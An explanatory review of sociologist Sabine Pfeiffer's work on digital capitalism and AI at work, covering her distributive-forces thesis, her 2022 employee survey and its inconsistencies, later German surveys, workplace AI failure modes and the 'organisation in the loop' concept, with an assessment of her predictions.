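Her difference with the German sociologist Philipp Staab is narrower. In *Splitter einer Zwischenevaluation* (2024), a joint review of six books on digitalisation, Dreyer, Ottaiano and colleagues explain that Staab emphasises the private ownership of access to markets. An app store, for example, belongs to one company, which decides who may sell there and what sellers pay. Pfeiffer instead characterises digital markets by the fact that products no longer have to change owners. A streaming subscriber pays every month to watch films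 but never owns them, so the provider can sell the same thing again and again.

Amazon fits both Staab's and Pfeiffer's accounts. Pfeiffer calls it "merchant capital 4.0". A traditional merchant buys goods and hopes to resell them at a profit. Amazon, as Dreyer and colleagues summarise her analysis, earns money whenever other merchants sell on its site, and attracts more of them by promising a bigger market. It invests surplus capital in improving its distributive forces, and its sales data show which goods it can safely sell directly. Staab's theory explains why Amazon can charge the sellers, while Pfeiffer's explains why they are desperate enough to pay. The theories differ only over which feature should define digital capitalism, and Amazon is an awkward model for Pfeiffer's answer because it mostly sells physical goods that do change owners.

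### Is it new, and is it separate?

Merchants advertised, stored and shipped goods long before computers. In a favourable 2021 review of the German edition for the magazine *FIfF-Kommunikation*, Dagmar Boedicker points out that the link between overproduction and weak consumption isn't new either, since Marx had already seen it. Pfeiffer agrees, saying that distributive forces are old but become more important the longer capitalism lasts. In her view, digital technology now lets advertising and buying happen anywhere, including the living room.

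This reply is reasonable, but it means she now needs evidence that something has increased, and her figures on advertising and software don't show a steady rise. Mail-order catalogues also brought the market into people's homes, although sellers could not track which pages people looked at.

Dreyer and colleagues ask whether Pfeiffer's categories describe a general tendency or mainly Amazon. They don't think fitting mainly Amazon is necessarily a weakness, since a near-monopoly may be part of how such companies do business. But then the model can't spread very far, because not every seller can become the marketplace.

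They also ask whether production and IT services merge when a supplier licenses industrial software instead of selling it. The supplier still owns the program and remains directly involved in its customers' development processes. Pfeiffer admits that production and distribution are hard to separate in practice. When a carmaker reorganises its factory to meet unusual requests, the accountants book the expense under production, although much of it serves to win customers. Marx himself counted transport as production when goods must be moved before people can use them. Pfeiffer still wants to keep production and distribution apart in theory, even where companies mix them.

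Pfeiffer has a partial answer for software. In a passage that Boedicker quotes, she argues that code has a use, as a hammer does, because it makes some things possible and prevents others. Writing a program is then production, and selling access to it is distribution. This distinction works for a program that a company finishes and then sells. It works less well for a subscription, because the supplier changes the program while customers are using and paying for it, and learns from their use what to change next. Pfeiffer says that buying, using and creating value for others can now happen at the same time. Her distinction is therefore hardest to apply to the products she considers most typical of digital markets.

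In a review that shares the book's title, Chris Till (2024) praises the book as original but finds its choice of theorists somewhat idiosyncratic. Pfeiffer assumes that labour creates value and leaves out the debate over whether people who post on social media are doing unpaid work for the platforms. This omission matters because, if users' data are a product that platforms make and sell, Google and Facebook are producers as well as companies that help others sell. Till adds that Pfeiffer wrongly groups Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, with those who call users' activity labour, whereas Zuboff regards it as raw material.

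### AI that writes code and does research

Pfeiffer wrote the book when companies used AI mainly to forecast, recommend and sort. AI systems now also write software and do research, which makes them productive forces in Marx's original sense, since he counted science among them. A pharmaceutical company that uses AI to find a new drug is using it for production, however much the company later spends on marketing.

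Pfeiffer leaves room for such cases. She says that where companies use digital technology to create value, it works much like any other productive force, and that the new part is its use for selling. This view was easier to defend when the gains in production looked modest. Dreyer and colleagues summarise her as saying that companies can hardly become more efficient in production. In the English edition, she says more cautiously that companies still look for cheaper ways to produce. If AI makes software and research much cheaper, the claim as Dreyer and colleagues summarise it is wrong, and the claim that digital technology serves mainly to sell things becomes doubtful.

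Her account of competition could still hold. When anybody can produce a usable app in an afternoon, there will be many more apps, but people will have no more time to use them. Developers would then have to spend more on being noticed, as the shirt-makers did. Much AI is also sold by subscription or by the amount used, without a change of owner. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by tracking how much of their AI spending companies devote to development and production, and how much to marketing, logistics and sales forecasts. If production takes a growing share while the cost of winning each customer stays flat, Pfeiffer's thesis will describe the digital economy of the 2010s better than the one that followed.

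## AI at work: what employees want, where systems fail and what she predicts

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pfeiffer surveyed 2,018 working people in Germany online about AI at their workplace. Few of them had encountered AI there, so the survey, "KI als Kollegin?" ("AI as a colleague?"), mostly shows what employees expected of AI before they had used it. She draws on the results in her advice to companies.

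### The survey of 2022

Pfeiffer reports in *KI im Unternehmen* (2023) that only 11 percent of the employees surveyed had AI at their workplace, and for 60 percent it was not yet even a topic. Of those surveyed, 49 percent would accept AI under certain conditions, 37 percent could imagine it in principle and 14 percent rejected it in principle. Taking part in the design of such systems was important or very important to 82 percent, and 74 percent agreed that employees should have more co-determination on AI. Pfeiffer concludes that fear of AI is far from the dominant feeling among employees.

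The 14 percent figure does not fit the rest of her data. In the same article, she puts rejection at 6 percent among women and 9 percent among men, which cannot average 14 percent. Weighted by the share of men in the sample, these figures give about 8 percent, as do her figures by education. Pfeiffer's full account of the survey appeared in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (Heinlein and Huchler 2024). She repeats the 14 percent there without splitting it by sex, so the mismatch remains unexplained. By either figure, few people rejected AI outright.

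The two accounts also give different figures for risk and benefit. In the article, 25 percent expect AI to bring more benefit than risk for work and employment, and 22 percent expect more risk than benefit. The book chapter reverses these two figures. In both, 53 percent think risk and benefit are about equal.

Pfeiffer recruited the respondents through a survey company and used quotas to match the workforce by sex, age, industry and qualification. She acknowledges that an online panel can't be strictly representative, because that would require a random sample.

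The wish for more co-determination is also more complex than the 74 percent figure. When respondents ranked who should make the rules for AI at work, 31 percent gave first place to the company using it and 23 percent to technical standards. Unions and employers' associations, which negotiate collective agreements, came near the bottom, as did the EU. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, respondents trusted works councils (0.50) and unions (0.48) more than politicians (about 0.35) to make the right decisions. They seem to want the rules made close to their own work, which favours works councils over national agreements. More than a third said their employer had never actively involved them in a change of technology.

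### Four attitudes

In one part of the survey, respondents sorted 16 cards with statements about AI at work into a grid. Only one card could go at each end, so they had to weigh the statements against each other. Pfeiffer then grouped people who had arranged the cards similarly and found four types. Their English names come from the translated edition, *AI as a Colleague* (2024).

The trouble-jugglers (30 percent) deal with disruptions and special cases, and want to be able to act when something goes wrong. They object to stepping in only when the AI is stuck, and to answering for its mistakes. The work-focused (31 percent) want AI to run quietly like any other equipment, and expect somebody else to fix it. The responsibility-takers (18 percent) insist on making the final decision, since they are liable for it. The relief-seekers (22 percent) would gladly hand over boring tasks to have more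 time for difficult ones, but still want to know the reasons for the AI's decisions.

These differences matter when a company chooses a system. Dispatch software that processes orders silently and leaves every fault to the IT department would suit work-focused employees, but responsibility-takers would want a button to overrule the software.

Pfeiffer writes that the four types explain about two-thirds of the variation in how people sorted the cards, but the shares she lists for them add up to only 54 percent. She also concludes that people judge AI more from the perspective of their work than from general ideas about technology. The exercise can't establish this, because she asked them to imagine AI arriving at their own workplace and every card was about that. Better support comes from a June 2025 survey of 1,987 employed people, which Lünich, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Meinungsmonitor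 Künstliche Intelligenz. Nutzung und Bewertung von KI am Arbeitsplatz*. Attitudes differed markedly between occupational classes. Highly qualified and technical employees liked AI more and worried less about it, while people in less skilled jobs, or in jobs centred on contact with others, were more ambivalent.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Use of AI has grown quickly since 2022. Kunze, Opitz and Lauterbach (2025) of the University of Konstanz surveyed employees in 2024 for the *Konstanzer KI-Studie 2025* and surveyed some of them again a year later. *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, draws on telephone interviews with 1,003 people, 550 of them employed.

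| Survey | Date | Employed people | AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer | February 2022 | 2,018 | 11% have it at their workplace |
| Kunze and colleagues | March 2024 | 2,019 | 24% use it themselves |
| Kunze and colleagues | May 2025 | 1,024 | 35% use it themselves |
| Bitkom | February to March 2026 | 550 | 48% use it at least occasionally |

The survey questions differ, so the table shows the direction of change better than its speed. Pfeiffer mentions an earlier survey, from 2019, in which a quarter of employees said they used AI at least rarely. AI use is unlikely to have more than halved over the next three years. People may not recognise AI inside ordinary software, and their answers depend on how the question describes AI.

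Differences in wording also make it hard to say whether opposition has grown. In Bitkom's survey, 45 percent of employed people did not want AI to support them at work, and 49 percent wanted an AI as a personal assistant. The 45 percent is far above the 14 percent in Pfeiffer's survey, but Pfeiffer offered the answer "under certain conditions" and Bitkom didn't, so people who would accept AI only with proper training had to answer for or against it.

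Her finding that employees worry more about other people's jobs than about their own has held up better. In 2022, 65 percent expected AI to replace other people's work, while 32 percent thought their own was at risk. In 2025, the Konstanz researchers found a similar gap: 46 percent expected automation and AI to put heavy pressure on the labour market within ten years, but only 20 percent feared for their own job. Anicker, Lünich and colleagues found in early 2025 that employed people felt rather positive about AI, except when asked about their own working conditions.

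When Bitkom asked in 2026 about the main disadvantages of AI at work, the most common answer, at 62 percent, was uncertainty about who is responsible for errors, a problem Pfeiffer had been writing about for years. Only 22 percent named the possible loss of their job.

### Errors that look like correct answers

In her 2023 article, Pfeiffer lists 15 problems that companies face when they use AI. She leaves out bias and the "black box", which others had already discussed at length. Some are management mistakes, such as using AI where a fixed rule or an ordinary database would do the job more cheaply. Others come from the data. A company that expected a "data lake" may have only "data puddles", which are too small for a system to learn from reliably.

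Three problems are harder to avoid, and all three can arise in one of her examples, an AI that checks images of cast gearbox parts for defects.

She calls the first the double-blind problem. When most machines fail, somebody notices at once, because the press stops or the drill breaks. But if the AI passes a cracked casting, the result looks exactly like a correct one, and a result that looks strange may still be right. She slightly overstates the contrast with older technology, because the assembly workers she had interviewed years earlier also had to work out for themselves when a sensor was stuck. A human inspector who overlooks a crack gives no warning either.

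The second problem is attention. Suppose the system judges 1,000 castings a day and is right 98 percent of the time. An inspector who checks its verdicts will find up to 20 mistakes a day and has good reason to stay alert. If the company improves the system to 99.9 percent, there is only one mistake a day, and after a few weeks most people would stop looking closely. Pfeiffer points out that control room operators have long had the same difficulty. The better system is still safer overall, because at most one bad part a day gets through, whereas an inspector who caught half of the 20 mistakes let ten through. But the company can no longer count on the inspector to catch the one that remains, so a bad part may end up in a car.

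Finally, models become less reliable with age. If the foundry switches to a different alloy, the surface of the castings may reflect light differently, and a system trained on the old parts will make more mistakes even though the system itself hasn't changed. Pfeiffer calls this external wear. She also describes an internal kind, in which a system that keeps learning drifts towards the average and treats rare but important observations as outliers. A company can prevent this by freezing the model, but a frozen model can't adapt to the new alloy, so somebody has to decide when to retrain it and on which data.

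### From the human to the organisation in the loop

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI proposes before anything happens. Because of the three problems Pfeiffer describes, this is not enough. The inspector can't recognise a wrong verdict by looking at it, and will become less attentive as the system improves. One person also can't see from a single casting that the model is ageing. To detect that, someone has to compare verdicts with later customer complaints over weeks, and that person needs the authority to stop the system.

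Pfeiffer therefore wants the "organisation in the loop", an idea she developed with Thomas Herrmann. Their paper *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept* (2023) distinguishes four recurring activities: using the AI, adapting it, doing the original task with its help, and responding when circumstances change. In the foundry, the inspector uses the AI's verdicts, a technician retrains the model, and the quality department remains responsible for sound gearboxes. Purchasing has to tell the others when a new alloy is coming, because without that warning even the most careful inspector won't help much.

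They first developed this framework for predictive maintenance, in which AI estimates when a machine will need repair, and then applied it to medical imaging. The original version was based on two cases, which show that these activities exist but are too few to establish that companies which organise them well have fewer accidents.

Pfeiffer advises companies to bring experienced staff into AI projects from the start. Companies often leave these projects to computer scientists and involve the people who know the work late, sometimes only to label training data. She estimates that almost 15 percent of employees already have AI-related skills, more than enough for companies to find people who understand both AI and the work.

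She adds that good organisation can't replace legal rights. An agreement between employer and works council usually covers a system as it is on the day they sign, but software that keeps learning may behave differently a year later. Pfeiffer therefore takes up the idea of a "co-determined algorithm", in which the agreed rules become part of the software. In the foundry, employer and council might agree that the system must never record how fast each inspector works, and that it must hand all decisions back to people if its error rate passes a fixed limit. Programmers can build in both rules, but a rule that the system should respect the inspectors' experience would be much harder to program.

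The idea suits software that a company builds or adapts for itself. It is less suited to the general assistants that have spread since 2022, because a works council in Bavaria has no say in how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. The council can still negotiate which tasks employees may use it for and what data they may enter. But according to Bitkom, 12 percent of those who use AI at work do so without their employer's knowledge, so the organisation is not in the loop in those cases.

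### What she predicts

Pfeiffer has become more outspoken about the limits of AI as the systems have improved. In August 2025 she told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that she did not expect mass unemployment or the end of whole industries, and that people would still be ahead of AI in 2035 (bidt, *SZ interview with sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer*). She expects AI to take over some human activities by then. It might book appointments for a doctor's surgery, but the surgery would still need assistants to measure blood pressure. In an interview with *Der Standard* that December, she pointed out that the forecasts about every second job had not come true, and doubted that the technology was mature enough to replace people completely (bidt, *How is artificial intelligence changing our working world?*).

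Pfeiffer (2026) puts the case most sharply in *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?*, a one-page commentary on Germany's shortage of skilled workers. AI is "automated statistics", she writes, and remains prone to error even with the best data. She also does not expect robots in the near future that can serve drinks in a crowded bar, lay cables in an old building or put compression stockings on a patient. She had already used the stockings as a test for a care robot in 2023. She would rather see AI take over nurses' paperwork, but even this creates new tasks, because somebody has to check the results, train the staff and keep the data in order. She sees no gains in productivity from AI despite enormous investment.

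She concedes that generative AI now simulates empathy convincingly, although people long thought empathy and creativity were beyond machines, and that junior developers suddenly cannot find jobs. She gives no figures for this last point and does not pursue it, although it affects her own theory. If people acquire labouring capacity by doing the work, a company that stops hiring beginners will later lack experienced developers who could check what the AI has written.

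### How her claims hold up

Pfeiffer's description of AI as "automated statistics" has held up worst. In 2024, well before her commentary appeared, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, a score that would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Pfeiffer's phrase may still fairly describe how such systems learn, but in 2023 she went further and wrote that AI's supposed intelligence was no more than a prediction from past data. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the systems could not simply look up the solutions in past data.

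Pfeiffer's prediction that people will still be "ahead of AI in 2035" is too vague to test, because she doesn't say at what. Her claim that AI remains prone to error still holds. Mathematicians can trust AlphaProof's proofs, even though the AI may make errors on the way, because the program Lean checks them. Lean also solves the double-blind problem, but only for work that a computer can check like this, and nobody has such a checker for a therapy recommendation or a decision to dismiss an employee.

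Driverless taxis are evidence against her argument about experience and also against the general limit she sets for AI in the physical world. Traffic is physical, crowded and full of surprises, so that limit is wrong, or at least much further away than she suggests. Her narrower prediction about care robots is still open, because driving well does not show that a machine can dress a frail patient.

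The German surveys don't contradict her on mass unemployment, but they are no longer entirely reassuring. In early 2026, 22 percent of employed people told Bitkom that their company had cut jobs or left them unfilled because of AI. This figure can't be converted into a number of lost jobs, because all 5,000 employees of a company could say yes if it left a single post unfilled. Her own argument from failed forecasts is weak. In 2019 she told the Bundestag that past data are of little use for predicting disruptive change. If that is true, the failure of forecasts made in 2013 is a poor guide to what much more capable systems will do by 2035.

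Her claim about productivity is harder to judge because she refers to recent studies without naming them. She compares the situation with the productivity paradox of earlier information technology, when companies bought computers for years but economists could not find the benefit in the statistics. The comparison should make her cautious, since American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s.

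*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports her emphasis on organisation. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform the economy, and argue that AI, too, can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Her case for the organisation in the loop therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak. A company needs good procedures at least as much when a system is nearly always right and its staff have stopped checking.

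Pfeiffer warns about accidents and bad decisions at work, such as a faulty gearbox or a wrong diagnosis. Her 2023 article and 2026 commentary don't discuss catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could escape human control or cause deaths on a huge scale, and bidt's summaries of her interviews don't mention it. Her view of that risk is unknown and can't be inferred from her doubts about AI's abilities.
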